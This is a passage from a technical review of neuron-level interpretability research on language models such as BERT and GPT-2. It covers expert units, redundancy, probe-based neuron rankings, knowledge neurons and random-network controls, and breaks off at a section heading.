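In RoBERTa Large, a typical word meaning had seven experts, out of 221,184 units, with an average precision of at least 0.95. For 1,344 of the 1,641 concepts, however, the negative sentences did not contain the word, so a unit that merely detects the word "chair" would look like an expert on chairs. The other 297 concepts are a harder test because the positive and negative sentences contain the same word with different meanings. At the study's strictest cut-offs, RoBERTa Large had experts for 197 of the 1,344 easier concepts but only 15 of the 297 harder ones.

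Some results do suggest that the units respond to meaning. Among the top 1 per cent of units for each concept, those for "chair" as a seat overlapped most with those for "table", while those for "chair" as a professorship overlapped with those for "fellow" and "director". In GPT-2 Large, the MLP's widening layers detected about 3.5 times as many concepts as the corresponding attention layers, which are only slightly smaller. This fits the argument that MLP hidden units have a privileged basis.

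Suau and colleagues also report that models with experts for more concepts did better on standard benchmarks, with an r² of 0.833. That comparison covered at most five models, and the researchers chose the cut-offs to maximise the correlation.

The researchers tested whether expert units affect generation by fixing the top units for a concept at the values typical of sentences that contain it. They then had GPT-2 Large continue the prompt "Once upon a time". With 60 units fixed for "bird", the text mentioned "an invasion of house sparrows". With 200 units fixed, it deteriorated into repetitions of "bird".

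Single samples are weak evidence, but Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-trained Language Models*, also measured the effect quantitatively. They fixed the activations of 30 units for the concept "man" and measured the probability that the model would continue "The nurse said that" with "he". The top 30 units raised this probability more than 30 random units or any lower-ranked group of 30. The probability generally fell for lower-ranked groups, but it rose again for units 121 to 150. The researchers suggest that the ranking may have missed some good expert units, or that units should be chosen jointly.

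When they set the expert units to zero, the concept did not disappear. They write that expert units are useful "to *induce* a concept, but not to *remove* it", but do not explain why. Zero may not be the value that a unit takes when the concept is absent, or other units may carry the same information.

### Redundancy and minimal sets

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, measured how much the neurons of BERT and XLNet overlap. They ran about 44,000 tokens through each model and computed the correlation between every pair of the 9,984 layer outputs. They then grouped the neurons into clusters, with the distance between two neurons defined as

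distance = 1 − |correlation|

They kept one neuron at random from each cluster and discarded the rest. If probes trained on the remaining neurons did as well as probes trained on all the neurons, they concluded that the discarded ones were redundant. On average across 11 tasks, they could discard 85 per cent of BERT's neurons and 92 per cent of XLNet's with no loss of accuracy.

The researchers reached these figures with a distance threshold of 0.7, which lets neurons with correlations of only about 0.3 share a cluster. "Redundant" neurons are therefore not necessarily duplicates, since two neurons with a correlation of 0.3 share less than a tenth of their variance. The finding reflects the tasks as well as the neurons. About 1,500 of BERT's neurons contain everything a linear probe needs for these 11 tasks.

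With a much stricter threshold, about 95 per cent of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or neighbouring ones. Some of this overlap follows from the architecture. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the value at position 300 stays largely the same from one block to the next. A total of 9,984 neurons (13 layers of 768) therefore counts many of the same signals repeatedly.

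When neurons are redundant, a task can have more than one minimal set of neurons. Suppose a tagging task needs two signals, number and tense. Neuron 1 in layer 2 and neuron 2 in layer 6 both carry number, while neuron 3 in layer 2 and neuron 4 in layer 9 both carry tense. Pairing either number neuron with either tense neuron gives four minimal sets, all with the same accuracy. A researcher whose ranking returned neurons 1 and 3 would report that the information is localised in layer 2, while one whose ranking returned neurons 2 and 4 would report that it is distributed over the middle and upper layers.

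Durrani and colleagues found BERT's top part-of-speech neurons in all 13 layers. In their redundancy study, Dalvi and colleagues first found the lowest layers that performed well enough, then removed redundant neurons. This left 300 neurons from the embeddings and the first two blocks, which gave 93.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.2 per cent for the whole model. Both small sets of neurons work, and Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking method extracts "only one minimal set".

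As with the sentiment neuron, high accuracy from a small set of neurons does not show that other neurons lack the information. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) compared the top and bottom 5 per cent of neurons in a part-of-speech ranking, both in pretrained models and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). The table gives percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

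| Model | Top 5%, pretrained | Bottom 5%, pretrained | Top 5%, fine-tuned | Bottom 5%, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 94.2 |
| RoBERTa | 96.7 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 60.4 |
| XLNet | 96.5 | 91.2 | 95.0 | 35.2 |

In pretrained BERT, the lowest-ranked neurons were only 1.1 points worse than the highest-ranked ones. By this measure BERT is more redundant than XLNet, whereas the clustering study found the opposite. Clustering depends on how strongly neurons correlate with each other, while the result for the bottom 5 per cent reflects how much one concept is repeated among neurons a probe doesn't need.

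Fine-tuning made information about parts of speech more localised in RoBERTa and XLNet. The lowest-ranked neurons lost much of this information, and the highest-ranked neurons shifted towards the lower layers. BERT changed little. Durrani and colleagues then removed the lower six layers of each model. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 78.4 per cent and RoBERTa's from 86.4 to 61.6 per cent. Removing the upper six layers lowered each model's accuracy by less than 3 points. The researchers attribute RoBERTa's larger loss to its linguistic information being concentrated in the lower layers. This is plausible, but removing half a network's layers also removes much besides linguistic information.

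## How the 2022 survey set neuron analysis apart from probing

By 2021, researchers were studying individual neurons in language models under several names, including units, features and experts. A survey by Sajjad and colleagues, released that year and published in a computational linguistics journal in November 2022, brought this work together under the name neuron analysis.

The 2022 survey defines neuron analysis by contrast with representation analysis, which studies what knowledge a model's vectors contain. Neuron analysis studies how that knowledge is structured: which concepts individual neurons learn, whether some neurons specialise, and how far the network concentrates, spreads or duplicates the information.

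### Five families and seven attributes

Sajjad and colleagues sort the methods into five families and compare them on seven attributes. Input is what a researcher starts with, such as a concept, and output is what the method returns, such as a list of neurons. Scope is global if the method describes a neuron's behaviour over many examples, and local if it covers one example at a time. The other four attributes are whether a method scales to large numbers of neurons, needs a person to interpret its results, needs labelled data, and connects its interpretation to the model's predictions.

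| Family | Example | Input | Output | Chief limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by a cell's value | Neuron | Concept | A person has to inspect every neuron, and the reading is subjective |
| Corpus-based | Suau and colleagues scored units by average precision | Concept | Neurons | It scores each neuron separately and so misses groups |
| Probing-based | Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by probe weight | Concept | Neurons | It needs labelled data, so it covers only concepts chosen in advance |
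| Causation-based | Lakretz and colleagues ablated units one at a time | Concept or output class | Neurons | Nobody can test every group of neurons |
| Miscellaneous | Bau and colleagues matched neurons across models | Neurons | Neurons | A person still has to work out what the neurons do |

Other corpus-based methods start from a neuron and look for a concept. Kádár and colleagues, for example, read the contexts that activated a unit most strongly. Sajjad and colleagues put Mu and Andreas's method among those that start from a concept, which is odd, because it takes a neuron and searches for a formula to describe it.

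Most of these searches can find only concepts that occur in the corpus. Sajjad and colleagues describe how Nina Poerner, Benjamin Roth and Hinrich Schütze got around this by generating new text that maximised a neuron's activation. This revealed that a neuron whose top examples were about horse racing responded to racing in general. But the generated text is often nonsense, which makes it hard to interpret by itself.

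Only two of the 12 methods in the survey's main comparison count as causal: ablation and knowledge attribution. Knowledge attribution uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, such as the answer to a factual question. The rating applies only to how a study found its neurons, not to what it did with them afterwards. Bau and colleagues count as non-causal because they found their neurons by correlation, although they then erased and overwrote them in the running model. Even so, Sajjad and colleagues acknowledge that most studies don't test causation in either their method or their evaluation.

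None of the 12 methods combines a global scope, high scalability and a causal test. Knowledge attribution scales well but explains one prediction at a time. Ablation can cover a whole corpus, but Sajjad and colleagues rate its scalability as only medium, and testing every possible group of neurons is infeasible. Lakretz and colleagues needed 1,300 ablations to test each unit of their LSTM individually. Testing every pair would have taken 844,350, and testing every set of ten, the size of the short-range group they removed, would have taken nearly 4 × 10²⁴.

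Researchers therefore use shortcuts. They ablate one neuron at a time, extend only the most promising sets, train a mask to select which neurons to remove, or cluster similar neurons first. Sajjad and colleagues warn that these methods are all approximations and can miss the right group of neurons.

### Findings, applications and open issues

According to the survey, neurons capture concepts ranging from word endings to syntactic dependencies. Lower layers deal mostly with words and higher layers with syntax. A small set of neurons is enough to predict a concept, although the network holds the same information elsewhere. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this redundancy partly to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off neurons so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. An earlier study of GloVe, a set of static word vectors, had found specialised neurons for word frequency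 in a version trained without dropout, while a version trained with dropout held the information more redundantly.

Some of these statements oversimplify the studies they summarize. Sajjad and colleagues write that fastText needs two neurons for any grammatical attribute and BERT up to 35, but the comparable figure for fastText in the study by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues was about ten. The summary of which layers hold which concepts also omits that BERT's top neurons were spread over the whole network, an exception the survey mentions elsewhere.

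The survey proposes four applications:

- **Controlling a model's output.** Researchers had changed the tense of translations and steered generated text towards a topic. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that the same approach could reduce bias.
- **Saving computation.** In their redundancy study, Dalvi and colleagues kept fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons for several tasks, retained more than 97 per cent of the performance, and made word-labelling tasks up to 6.2 times faster.
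- **Adapting a model to a new domain.** Shuhao Gu, Yang Feng and Wanying Xie removed a translation model's unimportant neurons and retrained what was left. They then restored the network to its original size and trained only the restored part on the new domain. The important neurons stayed fixed, which helped the model to keep its general ability.
- **Explaining predictions.** The formulas of Mu and Andreas can suggest changes to the input that will fool the model.

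The suggestion about bias is the least supported by the evidence, since Bau and colleagues rarely managed to change grammatical gender. Sajjad and colleagues call most of this research preliminary. They leave open whether every concept can be manipulated, and whether spreading a concept over many neurons makes it harder to control.

Sajjad and colleagues also list problems with the methods. Researchers had not agreed on which neurons in a model encode a concept, so they could not check a ranking against a correct answer or compare studies of the same model. Different methods tend to select different neurons, with visualisation favouring narrow concepts such as a single suffix and probes favouring broad ones such as nouns. Models may also learn categories that no linguist has labelled. Most methods ignore interactions between neurons, and Sajjad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested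 how well the elastic net handles groups of neurons.

### Neurons with several roles

In the survey, Sajjad and colleagues describe polysemous neurons, which respond to more than one concept. They cite a 2019 study of LSTMs by Ji Xin, Jimmy Lin and Yaoliang Yu, who found a few neurons that captured only one concept and others that captured several. They also list polysemous neurons as a difficulty for visualisation, because the same neuron can play different roles in different contexts.

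They use the term "polysemantic" loosely. Another of their examples is the tense neuron of Bau and colleagues, which is easy to interpret because present and past are two values of one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, gives a stricter definition. A neuron is polysemantic if it is highly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both.

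The survey does not list neurons with several roles among its open issues, although they affect rankings as well as visualisation. A ranking of neurons by how well they predict past tense, for example, does not show whether the top neuron also responds to place names, unless the researcher tests for place names too. Barez and colleagues see this problem as a reason to look for units other than neurons.

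### Single neurons in other surveys

Three years before the neuron survey, Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, covered some of the same studies without treating neurons as a separate subject. They place Karpathy and colleagues, Kádár and colleagues and the NeuroX toolkit under visualisation, and the erasure experiments of Bau and colleagues in a short section on other methods. They divide research on linguistic information by method, kind of information and part of the network, but the parts they list are vectors, gates and attention weights.

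The 2022 survey focused more on the gap between correlation and causation. In one translation study it describes, a classifier correctly predicted tense from the model's sentence vectors about 90 per cent of the time, but only 79 per cent of the translations had the right tense.

Belinkov's later review of probing contains little about individual neurons. It leaves out the work of Bau and colleagues and of Lakretz and colleagues because their interventions did not involve probes. It also does not discuss ranking neurons by probe weight, although Belinkov had helped to develop that method.

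Barez and colleagues instead draw their main boundary between mechanistic analyses and other kinds. They call an analysis mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. A probe qualifies only if a researcher uses its result to change the model. Most of the 12 neuron methods would also need a follow-up intervention to qualify. Sajjad was a senior adviser on the Barez survey.

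These surveys also give a different history from that of Sajjad and colleagues, who present neuron analysis as a recent branch that followed work on whole representations. Belinkov dates what may be the first probing studies to 2015, the year Karpathy and colleagues published their pictures of single cells. Belinkov and Glass trace the inspection of hidden units back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 matched unit activations in a small recurrent network to grammatical relations such as agreement.

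### The boundary with probing

A linear probe for tense produces two results. Its accuracy shows how well the whole vector predicts tense, which the survey calls representation analysis. Sorting its weights ranks the neurons, which the survey calls neuron analysis. Because the ranking comes from the same experiment, it has the weaknesses that Belinkov lists for probes, including memorisation and reliance on properties chosen in advance. Sajjad and colleagues raise the same problems with neuron-level probing.

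Belinkov's review names the redundancy study by Dalvi and colleagues as one of the few cases in which probing led to a practical improvement, while the review by Sajjad and colleagues presents the same study as an application of neuron analysis. Barez and colleagues describe ranking neurons by probe weights as an extension of probing, which seems the more accurate description.

Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, who wrote the survey, also had a stake in how it separated neuron analysis from probing. At least one of them co-wrote each of seven of the 35 works in its full list of methods, including four of the eight that use linear probes. They also co-wrote four of the seven neuron studies behind its conclusions about how networks organise knowledge. For an overview of representation analysis, they refer readers to a translation study they had written with Belinkov and Glass, and they cite neither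 of the two earlier reviews. The survey is therefore weak independent support for ranking neurons by probe weight, though this doesn't make its distinction wrong.

The survey's boundary runs together two separate choices, the unit that a researcher studies and the kind of evidence that the researcher collects. All four combinations exist:

| Unit | Reading activations | Changing the running model |
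|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | Train a probe to predict tense | Remove the part-of-speech information that linear probes find, then test word prediction |
| Individual neurons | Rank neurons by the probe's weights | Ablate a number unit, then test verb agreement |

The experiment in the top right cell comes from Yanai Elazar and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews. They found that a property could be easy to predict from a model's vectors even when removing it barely harmed the model's predictions. Dalvi and colleagues had already found much the same when they erased part-of-speech neurons from a translation model. The distinction between reading and changing activations therefore matters at both levels. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) separates the two choices more clearly by classifying research by its causal unit and, separately, by how it searches for that unit.

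Sajjad and colleagues' question is sounder than the methods they group under it. The two-neuron example showed that how a model arranges information is a different question from whether the information is there. But a ranking of neurons describes the model, rather than just a choice of coordinates, only if the basis is privileged. Barez and colleagues discuss this condition and the 2022 survey does not, although many of the BERT and XLNet rankings it covers are of residual-stream coordinates, where the case for treating each coordinate as a unit is weakest.

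## Whether ranked neurons are the ones a model uses, 2021 to 2024

Even where the coordinates are privileged, a ranking can mislead, because the neurons most useful to a probe may not be the ones the model relies on. Antverg and Belinkov, working within the same tradition, objected that researchers judged each ranking with the probe that had produced it, and measured whether neurons contain information without checking whether the model uses it.

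### Separating a ranking from its probe

Researchers usually test a ranking by training a probe, ranking the neurons with it, and measuring the same probe's accuracy with only the top few. High accuracy can come from a good ranking, but also from a probe that does well with almost any neurons. Suppose probe X is 90 per cent accurate with its top ten neurons and 88 per cent with ten random ones, while probe Y is 85 per cent accurate with its top ten and 60 per cent with ten random ones. X's ranking scores higher on the usual test, although it improves on random neurons by only 2 points, compared with 25 for Y's.

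Antverg and Belinkov therefore tried each ranking with more than one probe. They used the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues and the Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, along with the rankings these produce. They also introduced a ranking that needs no probe, which they call Probeless. For each value z of an attribute, it takes the average activation vector q(z) of the words with that value. The score of each neuron is then

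r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

with the sum running over pairs of values. A neuron that averages 0.8 on present-tense verbs and −0.4 on past-tense ones scores 1.2.

They took each ranking in its original and reversed order, added a random order, and fed the top neurons from each to both probes. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual BERT. The neurons were the 768 outputs of a layer, which are coordinates of the residual stream.

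In almost half of the combinations, the forward rankings beat the random order, which beat the reversed rankings, as expected. The rest fell into two unexpected patterns. In some, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random neurons, or even with those ranked lowest, than the linear probe was with the neurons it ranked highest. In others, the Gaussian probe was so inaccurate that the linear probe beat it with random neurons or a reversed ranking. In both cases, a researcher who compared only the probes' accuracies would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rankings.

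Part of the Gaussian probe's success comes from memorisation. On control tasks with random labels, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every combination, once the set of neurons was large enough.

Holding the probe fixed gives a fairer comparison of the rankings. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own on small sets of neurons, but its own ranking was better on larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually came behind both.

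### Why the best predictor may matter less

Suppose two neurons, P and Q, both carry information about tense, and the model's next step computes the score 0.5P + Q. The model produces the present form of a verb if the score is positive and the past form if it is negative. The last two columns show the score after a researcher replaces one neuron's value with its average for the other tense, which is 1 or −1 for P and 1.6 or −1.6 for Q.

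| Word | P | Q | Score | Score with P overwritten | Score with Q overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walks | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1.1 |
| sees | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| runs | 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| walked | −1 | −3 | −3.5 | −2.5 | 1.1 |
| saw | −1 | −2 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| ran | −1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

P predicts tense perfectly, and the best cut-off on Q gets five of the six words right. A linear probe with a very light penalty would give P nearly all the weight. But overwriting P changes the model's choice for only two words, while overwriting Q changes it for all six.

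Probeless ranks Q first because Q's averages differ by 3.2 and P's by 2. That ranking is correct here only because the model also gives Q a large weight. If the next step computed P + 0.1Q instead, overwriting P would change all six words and overwriting Q would change none. Both rankings would stay the same, since they depend only on activations and labels.

Which neuron looks more important also depends on the intervention. In the original model, setting Q to zero leaves a score of 0.5 or −0.5, which has the right sign for every word, so no results change. Setting P to zero changes the results for two words. Zero ablation therefore makes P look more important than Q, while overwriting does the reverse. This is because P is enough to decide the result when Q is zero, but not to overcome a wrong value of Q.

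### Changing the ranked neurons in BERT

Antverg and Belinkov tried both kinds of intervention on multilingual BERT, in English, Spanish and French. They changed the top-ranked neurons of one layer, ran the remaining layers, and looked at the word the model produced. For tense, a change from "makes" to "made" counted as a success, but a change to "prepared" did not, because it is a different verb.

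Zeroing neurons showed very little, and the three rankings gave much the same results. In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, had no effect on the output. With 600 to 700 set to zero, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation.

They then shifted the neurons towards the other value of the attribute:

new activation = old activation + α(q(z′) − q(z))

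Here z is the word's current value and z′ the desired one. The coefficient α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell towards zero further down the ranking. The method resembles the one Bau and colleagues used to change the tense of translations, except that it shifts each word's own activation instead of replacing it. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted Probeless's top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, 37 per cent of the words changed gender and otherwise stayed the same, compared with none when they zeroed those neurons.

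The table gives success rates in per cent for layer 12, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons shifted is in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51 (60) | 41 (120) | 46 (30) |
| English number | 11 (130) | 4 (60) | 17 (110) |
| Spanish number | 23 (150) | 16 (140) | 40 (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26 (130) | 16 (110) | 35 (60) |
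| French number | 7 (110) | 11 (150) | 33 (120) |

The methods rank in nearly the reverse of their order in the probing tests. Probeless, the weakest ranking in those tests, usually changed the most words, and the Gaussian ranking, which had been best for small sets, usually changed the fewest. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same.

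That conclusion is sound, but the evidence for Probeless itself is weaker than it looks. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference, so the top-ranked neurons tend to move furthest. This is close to the circularity that Antverg and Belinkov criticise in probing. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless overall. For English tense in layer 7, it changed 34 per cent of the words, compared with 9 per cent for Probeless.

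The experiment also tests a narrow kind of use. The researchers did not mask any words, so BERT could see the word it was reproducing. A neuron that matters for repeating "makes" may not matter for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

### Scoring methods by agreement

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) had no correct ranking to check methods against, so it scored each method by how far its top neurons matched those of other methods. It first showed that the usual accuracy test reveals little, because randomly chosen neurons also score well. A probe identifying one part of speech, where guessing would give 50 per cent, reached 81 per cent accuracy with 30 random BERT neurons and 92 per cent with 100. With the top 100 neurons chosen by the Probeless method, it reached 96 per cent.

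They compared six methods: Probeless, the Gaussian probe, linear probes with an L1, L2 or elastic-net penalty, and a ranking by intersection over union adapted from Mu and Andreas. The simpler of their two scores, AvgOverlap, computes the intersection over union between a method's top neurons and those of each other method, then averages the results. Suppose method A selects neurons 1, 2 and 3, method B selects 1, 2 and 4, and method C selects 7, 8 and 9. A and B share two of four neurons, an overlap of 0.5, and neither overlaps with C, so A and B score 0.25 each and C scores 0. The other score, NeuronVote, merges the other methods' lists, giving more points to higher-ranked neurons, and measures a method's overlap with the merged list.

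The table gives the averages for parts of speech in BERT.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Intersection over union | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random order | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Probeless shared up to 66 per cent of its top neurons with the elastic net and up to 55 per cent with L1, while L1 and the elastic net shared up to 64 per cent. The L2 ranking never shared more than 29 per cent with any other method. Only the closest pairs shared over 60 per cent, although Fan and colleagues write in their abstract that the ranking methods do.

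Agreement among methods does not show that their rankings are correct. In the example, C would score zero even if it were the only method that found the right neurons. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" and raise each other's scores. L1 and the elastic net come close to that, because their formulas differ only by the L2 term.

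All six methods also use the same activations and labels, and none changes the model. High agreement is a good sign that a ranking does not depend on one probe's peculiarities, but it provides no evidence about whether the model uses the neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) started from the model's output instead. They looked for neurons that help BERT fill in a fact, such as "Dublin" in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They measured the hidden units of the MLP layers at the blank, and hypothesised that these units work like entries in a memory, with each unit's output vector as the stored content.

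They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, a method for dividing responsibility for an output among the parts of a network:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value w, and P′ is the slope of P. In practice, they raised the neuron from zero to w̄ in 20 steps, averaged the slopes, and multiplied the average by w̄.

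Using only the slope at the normal activation could be misleading. Suppose a neuron's activation is normally 2, and the probability of "Dublin" rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.7 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At 2 the slope is zero, so the neuron would seem irrelevant. Over the whole path from 0 to 2, the slope averages 0.3 (0.6 for the first half and 0 for the second), so the score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

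That is also the total rise in probability. Since the definition varies only one neuron, the integral always equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone. Like zero ablation, the score can therefore miss a neuron that has a backup.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the maximum. To remove neurons that respond to the wording, they then kept only those shared by most paraphrases of the same fact. They adjusted the required share until each relation, such as "capital of", had between two and five neurons per fact on average. The final average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore mostly reflects this setting rather than how compactly BERT stores facts.

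Sajjad and colleagues note that such attribution methods identify neurons that matter to a prediction without showing what concept the neurons have learned. Dai and colleagues worked around this by treating each fact as its own concept.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. When the researchers instead chose neurons by their activation, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47 per cent and doubling them lowered it by 1.27 per cent. These are relative changes, so zeroing a fact's neurons would reduce a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35, and BERT might well still give the right answer.

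The zeroing result follows partly from how the neurons were selected, because a high score already means that zeroing the neuron lowers the probability. Doubling is a better test, since the score does not measure it. There is also good evidence that the neurons are specific. Pairs of facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons on average. On web text, a fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in passages containing both the subject and the hidden answer, and 0.019 in passages chosen only for containing the subject.

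Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, and in none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the chosen neurons are active on the prompt and can affect the answer. But it is weak evidence about where BERT had stored the fact, because an active neuron can output a new vector whether or not its old one contained the fact.

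### Applying the method to grammar

If the method finds stored knowledge, it should behave differently on something that isn't a fact about the world. Niu, Liu and colleagues applied it to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". They took 283 determiner-noun combinations from these sentences and put each into 1,000 contexts.

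The method found neurons for grammatical number in BERT as readily as it had found fact neurons. Neuron 1094 in layer 9 qualified for every combination with "these" or "those" and none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 qualified for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones. Zeroing neuron 1094 lowered the probability of plural determiners, including "two" and "several", which the search had not used. It also raised the probability of most singular determiners. Zeroing neuron 2096 had similar but weaker effects.

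The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons and were about equally localised. Niu and colleagues infer that BERT may handle facts and grammar with the same mechanism. They argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns make some words more likely in some contexts.

They argue, among other things, that zeroing the neurons seldom changed BERT's choice of determiner. In the main test, BERT chose the correct determiner in every sentence before the edit and in 94.8 per cent of them afterwards. This 5.2-point drop was the largest in any test they report. For facts, they cite another team's evaluation, in which the editing method succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

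They also argue that the neurons follow word frequencies instead of grammar. Zeroing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical with a singular noun. This argument is less convincing because "scattered" usually accompanies plural nouns. A model that predicts words well should therefore give it a lower probability after losing evidence of a plural. Zeroing a neuron that represented grammatical number perfectly would have the same effect.

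For their strongest argument, they tested whether edits hold when the prompt is phrased differently. They used ROME, a related method that edits the weights of an MLP layer and almost always changes the target answer. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". If "knowledge" has its ordinary meaning, a stored fact should not depend so heavily on its wording.

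*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that knowledge neurons route information rather than store it. The researchers applied the attribution method to one layer of a left-to-right language model, using 20 prompts about different facts. Eight neurons appeared among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, which would be odd if each stored a particular fact. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Three of the eight have the same layer and index numbers as neurons that Niu and colleagues found for masculine pronouns in GPT-2, so the method may return the same influential neurons whatever the topic.

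This result may not apply to BERT, where Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between relations, and *Darkness Visible* leaves that question open. The result is also hard to reconcile with the definition of the score. A positive score means that zeroing the neuron alone lowers the probability of the answer, so the rise must come from interactions between the 20 neurons or from differences in how the researchers computed the scores.

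### What can be said for knowledge neurons

Redundancy could explain why the edits have weak effects. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, separate subsets that can each express the same fact, so zeroing one subset may change little. The effect may also depend on the sentence, since the number units of Lakretz and colleagues mattered mainly when a second noun intervened. The determiner in "those horses" is right next to its noun, so a small effect there does not show that the number neuron is unimportant in harder sentences.

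*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) offers the best reply. It looks for neurons tied to an entity, such as a person, rather than to a single fact. The researchers recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the entity's name and searched for one that stayed stable across many prompts about that entity. Suppressing such a neuron made the model lose facts about that entity in particular. Activating a single neuron was often enough to make the model recall facts that fit the entity, and the researchers compared this with activating the wrong entity's neuron.

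These results counter the objection that single neurons have only slight effects, and an intervention that restores recall is stronger evidence than one that only damages it. They do not show that the neuron contains the facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* calls such neurons "access points", which is compatible with later layers supplying the facts. Niu and colleagues were therefore probably right to reject the idea that a few neurons store the facts, but a low rate of changed answers was not a good reason to think that single neurons have little influence.

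### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Its title compares these explanations to the result of a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests they ran.

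To measure the problem, the researchers trained probes on the layers of BERT and on 100 randomly initialised copies. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained model did clearly better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words are usually nouns. The researchers point out that the other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already present in the input. The effect of training is the difference between the trained network and the random ones.

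The test works for any method that produces a score. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random ones, counts how many random networks score at least as high, and computes

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. Related controls include shuffling the labels, randomising a single block, using a partly trained model, and randomly rotating a layer's activations. Sajjad and colleagues report that Dalvi and colleagues had already used randomly initialised neurons to check their probes.

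These experiments tested whole layers, but rotation matters especially for neuron rankings. As in the two-neuron example at the start, a rotation mixes the vector's coordinates but preserves its information. If the top ten rotated coordinates predict tense as well as the top ten neurons do, the ranking is evidence that the vector contains information about tense, but not that neurons are special. Neither Antverg and Belinkov nor Fan and colleagues report this control.

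More than one explanation can fit the same ablations, so causal claims need a further check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with two components, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Zeroing either one leaves the output unchanged, because the other still carries the input. A researcher could therefore explain the network's behaviour perfectly with A alone or with B alone. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B, and the same experiment on B rules out the one that uses only A.

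## Polysemantic neurons and the turn to learned features, 2021 to 2024

Antverg and Belinkov questioned whether researchers were ranking the right neurons, and another group that year questioned how researchers labeled them. Researchers had often named a neuron after what the examples that activated it most strongly had in common, but those examples varied with the text used. Many neurons also proved to be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. By 2023, some researchers no longer treated the neuron as the natural unit of study and were training second networks to find better units.

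### One neuron on four datasets

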